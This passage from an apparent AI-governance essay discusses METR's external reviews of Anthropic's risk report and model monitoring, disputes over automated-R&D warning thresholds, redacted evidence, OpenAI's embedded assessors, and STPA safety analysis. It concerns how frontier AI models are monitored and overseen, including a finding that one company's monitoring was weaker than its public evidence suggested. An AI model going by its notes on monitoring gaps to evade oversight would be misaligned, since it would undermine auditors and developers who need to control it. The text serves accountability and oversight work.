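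Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for the two-tier disclosure that Carlucci and colleagues propose, because an outsider with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The review was brief and relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

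Other METR researchers had much more access in November, when they studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and adjust its safeguards.

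METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared the same day. Its reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

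An early warning threshold is a leading indicator, and the dispute illustrates the danger of letting the company it would restrain do the measuring. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous risk report. A revision may well improve a threshold, but an auditor should ask who approved it and whether the company was close to the old threshold when it made the change.

The November assessment was a voluntary version of two-tier disclosure. Its serious flaw was that Anthropic decided what the public could see, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, a legitimate concern that also suits its own interests. METR could say that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms. Readers still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust, which a regulator who saw the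 full evidence would not have to do.

OpenAI is trying a similar arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The terms include procedures for resolving disputes and "cool off" periods to limit conflicts of interest. If the assessors also examine management decisions, they could cover the part of the company that METR had to leave out of its investigation of the breach.

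### Companies' own use of STPA

Of the large AI developers, Google has the clearest link to STPA. Its engineers ran the pilot that applied the method to the reliability of the company's services, and Google researchers, including Renee Shelby and Andrew Smart, co-wrote the study that applied it to image generators. Neither is evidence that the teams who train Google's most capable models use STPA.

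OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework draws on ISO 42001, NIST's framework, frontier safety laws and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, none of which is a system-theoretic method. OpenAI instead estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risks, a quantitative approach that Leveson distrusts for new kinds of system. It says its approach to the fourth, manipulation, is still at an early stage.

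Companies may also use STPA without publishing anything about it, because a good analysis lists the weaknesses of a working system. The engineering body SAE International published an STPA standard for all industries in March 2025, so companies no longer have to invent their own procedure. An embedded assessor could quickly find out whether a company has done such an analysis by asking for its control structure diagram and checking who it lists as responsible for pausing a model.
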